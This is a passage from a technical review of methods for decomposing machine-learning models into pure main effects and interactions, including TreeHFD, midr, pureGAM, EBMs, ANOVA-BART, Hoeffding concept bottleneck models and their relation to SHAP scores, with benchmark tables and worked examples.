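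Even after squeezing, the theorem doesn't apply to every input. A squeezed Gaussian input lies in the required interval, but its density falls to zero at both ends. Inputs such as the season or a holiday indicator take only a few values and have no density. In a simulation with three Gaussian inputs correlated at 0.5, the estimated main effects still followed the true ones closely, and the estimated effect of the input that the function ignored was almost zero.

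The cancellation that gives hierarchical orthogonality is exact only if the density in the denominator is the true one. An error in that density leaves some of the main effects in the interactions, so the paper's claim that density estimates need to capture only a global trend to guarantee orthogonality is too optimistic. On real data, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.096, counting only interactions with at least 1% of the variance. Orthogonality is therefore approximate, though the error is small enough for most plots.

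### Six tabular datasets

Ferrere and colleagues tested the estimator on XGBoost models with up to ten levels per tree, on neural networks with three hidden layers, and on EBMs. For three of the datasets, they also tested it on neural additive models (NAMs), which sum the outputs of one small network per input. The table gives the reconstruction $R^2$. The label "pairs" means the decomposition included pairwise effects, and "main" means it stopped at main effects.

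| Dataset | Rows, inputs | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 17,379, 8 | 0.92 (pairs) | 0.91 (pairs) | 0.96 (pairs) | – |
| California Housing | 20,640, 8 | 0.86 (pairs) | 0.88 (main) | 0.89 (pairs) | 0.94 (main) |
| Census Income | 48,842, 14 | 0.91 (main) | 0.94 (main) | 0.90 (main) | – |
| Electrical Grid | 10,000, 12 | 0.89 (pairs) | 0.95 (pairs) | 0.99 (pairs) | 1.00 (main) |
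| Pima Diabetes | 768, 8 | 0.85 (pairs) | 0.99 (pairs) | 0.97 (pairs) | 1.00 (main) |
| Superconductivity | 21,263, 81 | 0.86 (main) | 0.89 (main) | 0.88 (main) | – |

Every figure is above 0.8, and on Census Income and Superconductivity the main effects alone were enough. The fits took between 0.01 and 11 seconds on a laptop.

The EBM and NAM columns can be used to measure the estimator's own error. An EBM is a sum of one-input and two-input functions, so a perfect decomposition with pairs would reproduce it completely, but on California Housing the estimator reached only 0.89. A NAM has no interactions, so main effects should be enough to reproduce it, but the estimator reached 0.94. The missing 11% and 6% must come from the estimator, probably because degree-ten polynomials cannot follow sharp steps and bends. The 14% missing for XGBoost on the same data is therefore weak evidence of interactions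 between three or more inputs. With pairs, TreeHFD left out only 1% on this dataset, although for a different XGBoost model.

The paper suggests that reproducing all of the variance isn't desirable, because the last few percent are residual noise that makes SHAP plots ragged. This may be true of some models, but the missing 6% of the NAM is part of the curves the model uses, and someone explaining an individual prediction would want it.

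The Pima figures also need caution because using pairs of features and polynomials up to degree five gives 741 candidate functions for 768 rows. The selection step discards some of these functions, but a fit measured on the same rows would look good even if the decomposition were poor.

Ranking the inputs by the average size of their main effects gave an order similar to SHAP's. On five of the datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.91 with TreeSHAP for the XGBoost models, and 0.93 for the neural networks with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, a faster version for neural networks. The lowest value was 0.76, for XGBoost on Bike Sharing. There the second input accounted for 1.5% of the total importance by its main effect but 9.9% by TreeSHAP. If the inputs are in the order the paper lists them, this input is the day of the week, which matters mostly by changing the effect of the hour, and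 a main effect doesn't include that interaction.

### The midr package

Asashiba and colleagues' package midr, which computes the Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, avoids density estimates by imposing purity as a constraint on the fit. It represents each main effect by its values at a limited number of grid points and interpolates linearly between them, or uses one constant value per interval. It represents each pairwise interaction on the grid formed by combining the two inputs' grid points. It minimises the squared error over the data, subject to the condition that each interaction has a weighted mean of zero along every grid line. These are the row and column conditions of purification, with weights from the sample.

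The user supplies a dataset, a fitted model and a formula that lists the components to include. The package needs one prediction per row and never queries the model at artificial inputs. It can also plot an interaction only at points where there are data.

Asashiba and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated outcome with ten independent inputs,

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}.$$

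The last five of the ten inputs have no effect. A small neural network was trained on 2,000 rows and decomposed into ten main effects and 45 pairwise effects. The decomposition left unexplained 0.12% of the variance of the network's output on the training rows and 0.53% on 2,000 new rows. Both errors are small, but the error on new rows is more than four times as large. Measuring the error on new rows takes one more line of code, and doing so would have improved the tests of the two methods by Ferrere and colleagues.

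The running time depends mostly on the number of coefficients. With 25 grid points for each main effect and a 5 × 5 grid for each pair, eight inputs need 900 coefficients and 16 need 3,400. On 10,000 rows, the default solver for problems with a unique solution took 5 seconds for eight inputs and 50 seconds for 16. A faster solver took 18 seconds for 16 inputs, but it cannot detect when a solution is not unique. The slowest took half an hour. A 5 × 5 grid will blur an interaction with sharp edges, and doubling the grid's resolution in both directions quadruples the coefficients for every pair.

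### Comparing the methods

All the methods in this table are designed for hierarchical orthogonality. For a model made of trees or tables, using its structure is usually more accurate than treating it as a black box. For other models, midr is the easiest starting point when the inputs have mixed types. The inverse-probability functions suit purely categorical data in which most pairs of categories occur together.

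| Method | Access needed | Input types | Treatment of correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | The model's tables and a weight for each cell | Categorical or binned | Weighted row and column means | Low for pairs, with more passes at strong correlation |
| TreeHFD | The trees and a sample of inputs | Numeric, with categories as 0/1 columns | Orthogonality within each tree, on the sample | Under a minute for 100 trees and six inputs; exponential in tree depth |
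| Hooker's grid | Predictions at every grid point and a density estimate | Numeric or categorical | Density weights | Exponential in the number of inputs |
| Hierarchical Gram-Schmidt | A sample of inputs and outputs | Continuous | Subtraction of simpler functions, on the sample | 7,740 coefficients for eight inputs with triples |
| Inverse-probability functions | A sample of inputs and outputs | Categorical | Division by joint frequencies; pairs impure if cells are empty | Seconds for main effects, minutes for thousands of interactions |
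| Legendre functions over densities | A sample of inputs and outputs | Continuous, on a box | Division by estimated densities, so approximate | Up to 11 seconds on the six datasets |
| midr | A sample of inputs and outputs | Numeric or categorical | Constraints along each grid line | 50 seconds for 16 inputs and 10,000 rows |

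## Training a model whose parts are already pure

An analyst who is free to choose the model can fit a sum of one-input and two-input functions to the data from the start. Plotted curves and tables of these functions then show the whole model.

Decomposing afterwards is still necessary for auditing a model already in use, because a more readable replacement would make different predictions. It is also better when the outcome depends on interactions of three or more inputs, which a model limited to pairs can't learn. Otherwise the choice depends on how much the restriction reduces accuracy. Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* and found it almost as accurate as the best unrestricted models on their datasets. Their explanation is that limited data make functions of many inputs hard to estimate, so leaving them out removes more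 noise than it adds error.

Such a sum is not automatically pure, because ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions.

### Main effects first, then pairs

In its idealised form, GA2M starts with the best sum of one-input functions. It then finds the pair of inputs that best predicts the remaining error, adds a function of that pair, refits every function in the model, and repeats until accuracy stops improving. Refitting everything each time is slow, so the EBM works in two stages, as *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* describes. The first cycles through the inputs and fits small trees that each split on one input. The second keeps these main effects fixed and fits trees for selected pairs to the remaining error.

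A quick test called FAST selects the pairs. For each pair, it cuts the range of each input once, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each. It tries all the cuts and ranks the pairs by how much their best cuts reduce the squared error.

With only two inputs and enough data, fitting the main effects first and then the interaction gives the right decomposition, because the pure interaction is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting sum of one curve per input. When the inputs are correlated, the main effects absorb part of the interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* warns that this dilutes the interaction, but hierarchical orthogonality requires it.

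A third input can spoil the result. Take the earlier example in which $X_3$ equals the product of two independent inputs of ±1 in 90% of cases, and let the outcome be that product, $X_1X_2$. The first stage fits $0.8X_3$, as Maximum Interpretation Decomposition of order 1 did. The pair $(X_1, X_2)$ predicts $0.36X_1X_2$ of the remaining error, and no other pair predicts any of it. An EBM limited to one pair ends up with

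$$0.8X_3 + 0.36X_1X_2,$$

which leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. Fitting all the functions together would find $X_1X_2$ and leave nothing.

If the EBM can also use the pair $(X_1, X_3)$, later rounds of boosting put $-0.8X_3$ into that pair's table and raise the coefficient of $X_1X_2$ to 1. The predictions become perfect, but the plots show a main effect of $X_3$ and an apparent interaction that cancels it. Purification after training would remove both. It can't improve the one-pair model, whose components are already pure but whose predictions are worse.

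### Effects for inputs that do not matter

Bénard found a similar problem in a supplementary comparison of TreeHFD and the EBM on the six-input Gaussian function. The EBM recovered the nonzero components about as accurately as TreeHFD, although it used 25,000 rounds of boosting, compared with 100 for XGBoost. It also fitted small curves for $X_5$ and $X_6$, which do not affect the function. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 40,000 observations, TreeHFD's combined squared error for these two inputs fell from 0.0020 to 0.0006, while the EBM's stayed close to 0.025.

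The two-stage fit accounts for most of the persistent error, though the supplement does not explain it. For this function, the best sum of one-input functions includes $0.074(x^2-1)$ for each of the two irrelevant inputs, because those inputs are correlated with the inputs in the products. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The mean squares of these two curves add up to 0.022, close to the observed error, and no amount of data would remove the curves.

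The curves accurately describe the EBM, which does use $X_5$ and $X_6$. They are misleading only to a reader who wants to learn about the data.

Bénard also randomly split the Superconductivity data into two halves and fitted both methods to each. For the input shown, the EBM's main effect differed between the halves and TreeHFD's did not.

### Purity as a condition of training

*pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits all the components together and requires hierarchical orthogonality during training. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition solves the same problem, but its targets are a model's predictions instead of observed outcomes. Fitting the components together avoids the error in the $X_3$ example.

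For categorical inputs, pureGAM builds each component from codes that are pure by construction. For two bits that agree 80% of the time, the code is +1 when they agree and −4 when they differ, which is 0.4 times the inverse-probability function from the previous section. Any multiple of the code is also pure, so the coefficient can take any value during training. The formula for the code divides by the frequency of each combination, so every combination must occur in the data. For their simulations, Sun and colleagues added data points for any missing combinations.

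For numerical inputs, a component is a weighted average of values that the model learns at a sample of points, with more weight on nearby points. The training loss penalizes a component when its density-weighted average over one of its inputs differs from zero. These components are therefore only approximately pure, and how pure they are depends on the strength of the penalty and the quality of the density estimate. The loss as printed has no components that combine a numerical input with a categorical one, such as age with sex.

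An earlier neural-network model, GAMI-Net, uses a weaker condition called marginal clarity. It penalises an interaction for being correlated with the fitted main effects of the same two inputs. If both main effects are zero and the interaction contains the entire function, the correlations are zero and so is the penalty. GAMI-Net also considers a pair only if at least one of its inputs has a main effect, so it would miss an exclusive-or interaction.

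Sun and colleagues describe analysts who predicted how long people take to complete online questionnaires. The interaction between the numbers of text questions and multiple-choice questions subtracted 1.7 minutes when both were small and 3.7 minutes when both were large. It added 2 or 3.1 minutes when only one was large. The analysts concluded that people lose patience with long surveys and answer carelessly. However, every row and column of a pure interaction must average zero, so the signs in any pure 2 × 2 table alternate in this pattern or its reverse. The −3.7 means only that long surveys take less time than the two main effects together predict. Impatience is one possible reason, and total time may still rise with length.

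Sun and colleagues also say that one can delete unimportant components without retraining, because purity makes the components orthogonal. This is wrong when the inputs are dependent, because two main effects can then be correlated. Sun and colleagues' importance measure, like the index of Chastaing and colleagues, can also be close to zero for an input that matters.

### Trees that are pure for independent inputs

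Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, adapt BART, a method that models the outcome as a sum of random trees and samples many such sums that are plausible given the data. In their version, ANOVA-BART, every tree belongs to one component. It multiplies one factor for each input in the component:

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j \leq s_j,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{P(X_j\leq s_j)}{P(X_j>s_j)} & \text{if } x_j > s_j.\end{cases}$$

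If 80% of an input's values lie at or below the split point $s_j$, the factor is 1 for those values and −4 for the rest, so it averages zero. The product of the factors therefore also averages zero over each input, provided that the average weights that input's values by their overall frequencies, whatever values the other inputs take. This makes the product pure under the product of the marginal distributions.

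When the two inputs to AND are bits that agree 80% of the time, the condition gives the same components as for independent bits, including an interaction of ±0.25. In the actual data, that interaction averages 0.15 for either value of the first bit, so it still includes part of the function that simpler components could represent.

ANOVA-BART mainly adds an uncertainty band around each component's curve, computed from the sampled models. The analyst also doesn't have to set a maximum order in advance, because the sampling adds inputs to trees and removes them. Park and colleagues prove that the estimated components converge to the true ones if, among other conditions, the joint density of the inputs stays within fixed multiples of the product of the marginals. With pairwise interactions and the smoothest functions the theorem covers, halving the error takes roughly 16 times as much data.

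The recovery test used 1,000 observations of the simulated outcome that Asashiba and colleagues used to demonstrate midr. The outcome depends on five inputs, and the data contained 10, 50 or 100 inputs in total. The true components stood out among the ten largest. However, the inputs were independent, so their joint distribution was the product of the marginals, and the test does not show what happens when inputs are correlated.

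| Method | How it pursues purity | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Fits main effects first; needs purification afterwards | Whichever weights the analyst uses to purify |
| GAMI-Net | Penalises correlation with the fitted main effects, which is not sufficient | Joint |
| pureGAM, categorical inputs | By construction, if every combination occurs | Joint |
| pureGAM, numerical inputs | Penalty during training, so approximately | Joint, with an estimated density |
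| ANOVA-BART | By construction | Product of the marginals |

### Accuracy against unrestricted models

Sun and colleagues compared pureGAM, with interactions limited to pairs, with two other additive models and XGBoost on 23 datasets. For six of the datasets, the table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) as a fraction of the outcome's range.

| Dataset | pureGAM | GAMI-Net | EBM | XGBoost |
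|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Steel industry | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| California housing | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Electrical grid | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| Kinematics | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Airfoil | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.038 |

pureGAM had a lower error than the EBM on 18 of the 23 datasets. XGBoost beat pureGAM on 14, often by very little, but on the airfoil data pureGAM's error was 58% larger. The restriction to pairs is probably not the main reason for that gap. With main effects and pairs alone, TreeHFD reproduced an XGBoost model of the airfoil data to within 2% of its variance. An analyst could therefore train XGBoost, decompose it, and use the retained components as the model.

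Limiting each component to two inputs increases error when three-way interactions matter. On simulated data with such interactions, pureGAM limited to pairs had an error of 0.042, compared with 0.023 for XGBoost. Allowing triples reduced pureGAM's error to 0.013.

pureGAM also scored better than GAMI-Net on purity for all 23 datasets. This is weak evidence, because the score is the same quantity that pureGAM minimises in training, with the density that pureGAM itself estimated.

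Park and colleagues report that ANOVA-BART had a lower average error than BART on all seven real datasets, although most of the differences are no larger than the variation between random splits. The exception is Madelon, a classification task with 500 inputs, where ANOVA-BART ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87% of the time, compared with 77% for BART and 64% for a neural additive model extended to pairs of inputs. ANOVA-BART's largest component on Madelon was an interaction of three inputs.

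### From concept scores to image classes

Curves of single inputs are of little use for images, because the inputs are pixels. A concept bottleneck model first scores the image on named concepts, such as "beak" or "markings and lanes for traffic", and then predicts the class from the scores alone. Most versions combine the scores linearly, often with dozens of concepts per class. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* replaces the linear formula with a decomposed tree ensemble. The steps are:

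1. Score every image on every concept with CLIP, a neural network that represents images and texts as lists of numbers in the same space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's list and the concept's, rescaled so that the training images run from 0 to 1.
2. For each class, train XGBoost on all the scores to distinguish that class from the rest, and decompose its log-odds into main effects with TreeHFD.
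3. Keep the components with the largest share of the variance, up to a chosen average number of concepts per class.
4. If at least about 80% of a curve's total movement is upwards, require it to rise everywhere, and treat falling curves in the same way.
5. Retrain XGBoost with only these concepts and requirements, decompose it again, and shift each curve to start at zero.

The predicted class is the one with the largest sum. To explain a single prediction, the method finds a smallest sufficient set of concepts, meaning that the prediction would stay the same whatever scores the other concepts had. On average, this set contains about half of the selected concepts. For one satellite image of a highway, four of seven were sufficient.

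The researchers compared the method (HCBM) with a sparse linear model on the same CLIP scores. The table gives the accuracy averaged over classes, with 5 and with 10 concepts per class. In a separate test, they added a decoy for every concept by capping a copy of its score at the 80th percentile and adding noise. The last column gives the share of decoys among the selected concepts when the model used five concepts per class.

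| Dataset | Classes | Concepts available | 5 concepts: linear, HCBM | 10 concepts: linear, HCBM | Decoys: linear, HCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 533 | 0.575, 0.677 | 0.678, 0.704 | 78%, 0% |
| xView (overhead) | 3 | 73 | 0.906, 0.942 | 0.959, 0.964 | 59%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 175 | 0.951, 0.956 | 0.964, 0.962 | 35%, 0.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 10 | 100 | 0.830, 0.864 | 0.897, 0.900 | 50%, 0% |
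| RESISC (satellite) | 45 | 2,250 | 0.835, 0.845 | 0.883, 0.875 | 42%, 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 440 | 0.728, 0.722 | 0.773, 0.770 | 35%, 1.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 723 | 0.441, 0.404 | 0.645, 0.626 | 72%, 24% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,751 | 0.412, 0.605 | 0.621, 0.669 | 72%, 3.8% |

HCBM's advantage is greatest with few concepts and mostly disappears with ten. It does worse on CUB, which has only about 30 training images per class. The difference in decoys is much more consistent. A typical curve is flat, rises steeply once the score passes a threshold, then flattens again. A linear model can approximate this shape only by adding correlated concepts, as in the earlier example with a redundant input.

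With five concepts, replacing XGBoost and TreeHFD with an EBM raised accuracy to 0.737 on Waterbirds and 0.950 on xView, but accuracy on RESISC was only 0.172. The RESISC result is weak evidence about EBMs in general, because full training would have taken an estimated 200 hours and the researchers cut the boosting rounds from 50,000 to 1,000.

They also deleted concepts after training. On CIFAR-10, they removed the positive concepts that were clearly irrelevant to their class, 13 from the linear model and 5 from HCBM. The linear model's accuracy fell from 0.964 to 0.851 and HCBM's from 0.962 to 0.951. In another test, the training photographs of beds mostly contained cats and the test photographs contained dogs. Without the cat concept, the linear model recognised no beds, while HCBM still recognised 82% of them.

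The method can also imitate an existing object detector by learning its outputs instead of the true classes. With five concepts per class, it reproduced 65% to 76% of the variance of a detector's class scores on xView, compared with 40% to 52% for the linear version. It does not explain how the detector locates objects.

HCBM also does not explain the concept scores themselves. They come from CLIP, which is a black box, and a high score for "beak" means only that CLIP places the image near that word. On EuroSAT, HCBM uses "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for forest, perhaps because forests in satellite images have a blue-green colour that CLIP associates with water. The curve for this concept correctly shows how the score affects the prediction, but the score may be measuring colour. Checking this would require images that people have labelled with the concepts, and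 HCBM uses CLIP because such labels are rarely available.

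## Reading the parts beside one score per feature

When the inputs are independent, each SHAP score is a weighted sum of components of the Hoeffding decomposition. You can therefore compute the scores from the components, but you can't recover the components from the scores.

### Reading curves, heat maps and single predictions

The earlier function $2 + x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_1x_2$ has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. Its constant is 2, its main effects are $x_1^2 - 36.7$ and $36.7 - x_2^2$, and its interaction is $x_1x_2$.

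The main effect of $x_1$ is a U-shaped curve whose height is measured from the average prediction, in the units of the model's output. If the inputs are independent, the value of −36.7 at $x_1 = 0$ means that predictions with $x_1 = 0$ average 36.7 below the overall mean. The curve crosses zero near $x_1 = 6$, where the input's contribution is average. The input still matters there because the curve is steep.

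Between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 10$ the curve rises by 100, which is the change in the prediction averaged over $x_2$. To get the change for a particular $x_2$, the reader adds the change in the interaction to this average. The prediction rises by 200 if $x_2 = 10$ and doesn't change if $x_2 = -10$.

A heat map of a pair interaction shows the correction to add at each combination of inputs after summing the constant and the two curves, so a bright cell doesn't imply a high prediction. At (5, 10), the interaction is +50 but the prediction is −23. Each row averages zero, so any row that isn't all zeros contains both positive and negative values. Adding the two curves to the heat map gives the joint effect of the two inputs, which is worth plotting as well.

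For a single prediction, the components become a list of numbers. At (5, 10) these are the constant of 2, main effects of −11.7 and −63.3, and the interaction of +50. Finding the prediction with $x_1$ changed to 6 requires recomputing every component that contains $x_1$. The main effect of $x_1$ rises by 11 and the interaction by 10, which takes the prediction from −23 to −2. With eight inputs there are 36 main effects and pairs, so it helps to sort the terms by absolute size and group the small ones.

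### From components to SHAP scores

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players. The players are the inputs, and the total is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time in some order. At each step, we recompute the average prediction given the inputs revealed so far and credit the change to the newest one. An input's SHAP score is its average credit over all possible orders.

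When the inputs are independent, the average prediction for a known set of inputs is the sum of the components that involve only those inputs. A component of three inputs therefore enters the average at the moment we reveal the last of the three, and that input gets credit for all of it. In a random order, each of the three is equally likely to come last, so each gets a third on average. The same argument works for any number of inputs, and the score of input $i$ is

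$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

For a model with three inputs, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write this out as

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}.$$

They note that Owen divided variances among inputs in the same way in 2014. The formula for individual values appeared even earlier, in economic game theory.

In the example above, each input gets half of the +50 interaction. The scores are −11.7 + 25 = +13.3 for $x_1$ and −63.3 + 25 = −38.3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ has a negative main effect and a positive score.

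The link also explains why software can often compute scores quickly. With six inputs, the exact calculation needs the average prediction for 62 sets of known inputs, besides the overall average and the prediction itself. The shap package starts with the sets that contain only one input and the sets that lack only one. Herren and colleagues show that these 12 sets are enough to give the right scores for a function made of main effects and pairs. Revealing input $i$ first changes the average prediction by $f_i$, and revealing it last changes the average prediction by $f_i$ plus all of its pair interactions. The average of these two changes is $f_i$ plus half of each interaction, which is the input's score.

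### Scores for dependent inputs

The alternating sum of the values of sets of known inputs splits the prediction into parts that game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. Shapley scores share each dividend equally among the inputs it involves, whatever kind of average defines those values and whether or not the inputs are independent. With dependent inputs, however, the dividends are no longer the Hoeffding components. Herren and colleagues acknowledge in a 2026 revision that earlier versions of their paper did not distinguish the two results.

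With observational averages, the dividends are the alternating sums of conditional expectations that give components to inputs the model ignores. With interventional averages, they are the components built from partial dependence, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) shows. Ferrere and colleagues describe a third option, which is to keep the Hoeffding components and divide each equally among its inputs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that every decomposition corresponds to exactly one way of valuing sets of inputs, and so has its own Shapley scores.

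The product $x_1x_2$ of two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.5 shows how far these scores can differ. At (2, 0) the prediction is 0 and the constant is 0.5, so the scores must sum to −0.5.

| Parts that are shared | Main effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Interaction | Scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding components | +1.2, −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.55, −1.05 |
| Interventional dividends | −0.5, −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
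| Observational dividends | +1.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.75, −1.25 |

The first input raises the prediction under two of the rules and lowers it under the third. A report that gives "SHAP values" for correlated inputs should therefore state which kind of average was used to compute them.

### Different models with equal scores

The models $f = x_1x_2$ and $g = (x_1+x_2)/2$ each take two independent inputs, which are −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both models average 0 and return 1 at (1, 1).

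| Model | Main effects at (1, 1) | Interaction at (1, 1) | SHAP scores | Prediction after flipping $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1x_2$ | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| $g = (x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The scores are identical, but flipping $x_1$ lowers the prediction by 2 under $f$ and by 1 under $g$. The components differ, so a reader can tell the models apart immediately. If $x_1$ is unknown and $x_2 = 1$, the average prediction drops from 1 to 0 under $f$ and from 1 to 0.5 under $g$, so a score doesn't measure the effect of not knowing an input either.

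Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual scores can't show whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions. SHAP scores depend on the model's value at the point being explained and on averages over the reference distribution, so they contain no information about the slope there. Bordt and von Luxburg also reject the common belief that SHAP describes how the model behaves near that point.

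A score can also be zero because its parts cancel. Hiabu and colleagues use the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the interventional score of $x_1$ is 0 because the main effect is +0.4 and half of the interaction is −0.4. Switching to Hoeffding components would help only a little. If the inputs are Gaussian, the main effect is +1 and half of the interaction is −0.86, so the score would be 0.14.

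The cancellation also affects importance rankings, which usually average the absolute scores over many rows. For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with the same ±1 inputs, the average absolute score of $x_1$ is 1, the same as if the model were just $x_1$, even though the interaction has four times the variance of the main effect. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component before adding up the shares, which gives 2 instead of 1.

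SHAP users can partly remedy this by plotting an input's scores for many rows against its values. In the potato table, fertilizer F3 has a main effect of +19.4 kilograms, but its score is 24.7, 26.0, 13.0 or 14.1, depending on the variety. This vertical spread shows that fertilizer interacts with another input, but not which one. The four scores average 19.4 because the interaction averages zero. Ferrere and colleagues observed the same pattern in the Census Income data, where the main effect of age runs through the middle of the scattered scores.

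If the model has no interactions, there is no spread and the scores lose no information. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional scores then reproduce the model's one-input curves, even when the inputs are dependent. They checked this on an additive model of commuting data, where KernelSHAP's scores fell almost exactly on the model's own curve even though KernelSHAP is an approximation. Observational scores reproduce the curves in general only when the inputs are independent.

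*InstaSHAP* (2025) turns this result into a practical test. If an additive model trained on the same data matches the black box's accuracy, or can easily learn to imitate its predictions, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Imitation is the better criterion because two equally accurate models can compute very different functions. An analyst who already has a decomposition can instead check how much of the variance lies outside the main effects.

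### Scores for pairs of inputs

Several extensions of SHAP also score pairs or larger groups of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which cover groups of up to $n$ inputs and always sum to the prediction. At $n=1$ these are the ordinary SHAP scores, and at $n=d$ they are the full set of dividends.

In between, interactions of more than $n$ inputs still have to go somewhere. For three independent inputs and $n = 2$, their definition gives

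$$\Phi_{12} = f_{12} + \tfrac12 f_{123}, \qquad \Phi_1 = f_1 - \tfrac16 f_{123}.$$

The pair score includes half of the three-way interaction, and the single-input score is lower by a sixth of it. Two other extensions, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, distribute interactions above the chosen order differently. All three extensions agree if the model has no such interactions and either the averages are interventional or the inputs are independent. At $n=2$, any of them would correctly give the model $f$ above a pair score of 1 and the model $g$ two single-input scores of 0.5.

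Pair scores therefore resolve the objection about equal scores whenever interactions among three or more features are small. The choice of which distribution to average over remains open, and when features are dependent, a pair score is generally not a pure interaction.

High-order scores are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among $k$ inputs, using between 100 and a million samples for the averages. With enough samples, they estimated the three-way interaction precisely. They could detect the seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. Small samples also produced lower-order effects that the function does not have.

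### TreeHFD and TreeSHAP on the same models

Bénard compared TreeHFD with the version of TreeSHAP that returns pair scores, using both to explain the same XGBoost models of the nine datasets described earlier. TreeSHAP is fast because it replaces the exact averages with approximations computed from the trees.

The table compares TreeSHAP's largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects with the figures already given for TreeHFD. The last two columns measure local variability. For each row of the dataset, Bénard took the ten rows with the most similar value of one input, computed the variance of that input's main effect among them, and divided it by the main effect's variance over the whole dataset. The columns show the average of this ratio over rows and inputs.

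| Dataset | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP | Variability, TreeHFD | Variability, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.04 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Housing | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Concrete | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Nutrition | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Parkinson | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
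| Power Plant | – | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Superconductivity | – | – | 0.007 | 0.2 |

TreeHFD does better in every comparison, but both measures favour it by design. Its fitting procedure minimises the dependence of interactions on main effects. Each of its main effects is also a function of one input, so two rows with the same value of that input always get the same main effect, whereas TreeSHAP's can also depend on the other inputs. The table is still useful to someone who reads predictions one by one, because it shows how much TreeSHAP's "main effect" can change between two rows with nearly the same value of the input.

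On the California housing data, the interaction of longitude and latitude accounts for 16% of the variance in the model's output under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. The interaction's correlation with its two main effects is about 0.20 under TreeSHAP and 0.05 under TreeHFD. In the plots, TreeSHAP's longitude curve barely shows the peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, and TreeSHAP assigns the lower prices of northern and eastern California to the interaction. On the bike data, the two methods give similar shapes.

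In the simulation with six Gaussian inputs, Bénard could compare TreeSHAP with three sets of exact components because all three have formulas. The entries are mean squared distances.

| Component | From Hoeffding | From interventional | From observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| $X_2$ | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| $X_3$ | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| $X_4$ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
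| $X_5$, $X_6$ (each) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ with $X_2$ | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| $X_3$ with $X_4$ | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Although TreeSHAP is meant to estimate Shapley quantities, its estimates are closer to the Hoeffding components than to either Shapley target, except for the main effect of $X_2$. Bénard takes this as evidence of a strong connection that no theory yet explains.

Some of the gap arises because the interventional components in this example do not average zero. The main effect of $X_3$, for instance, is constant at −0.5, so a curve of zeros would be 0.25 away from it, about as far as TreeSHAP is. The distances therefore depend on both the shape of a component and its level, and centring all the components first would make the comparison fairer.

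TreeSHAP doesn't converge to the Hoeffding components either. Its total distance from them was 1.26 with 1,000 observations and 1.27 with 10,000, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Readers who want the interventional components can use glex, the R package by Hiabu and colleagues, which came within 0.03 of each main effect and 0.13 of each pair.

### Which is easier to interpret

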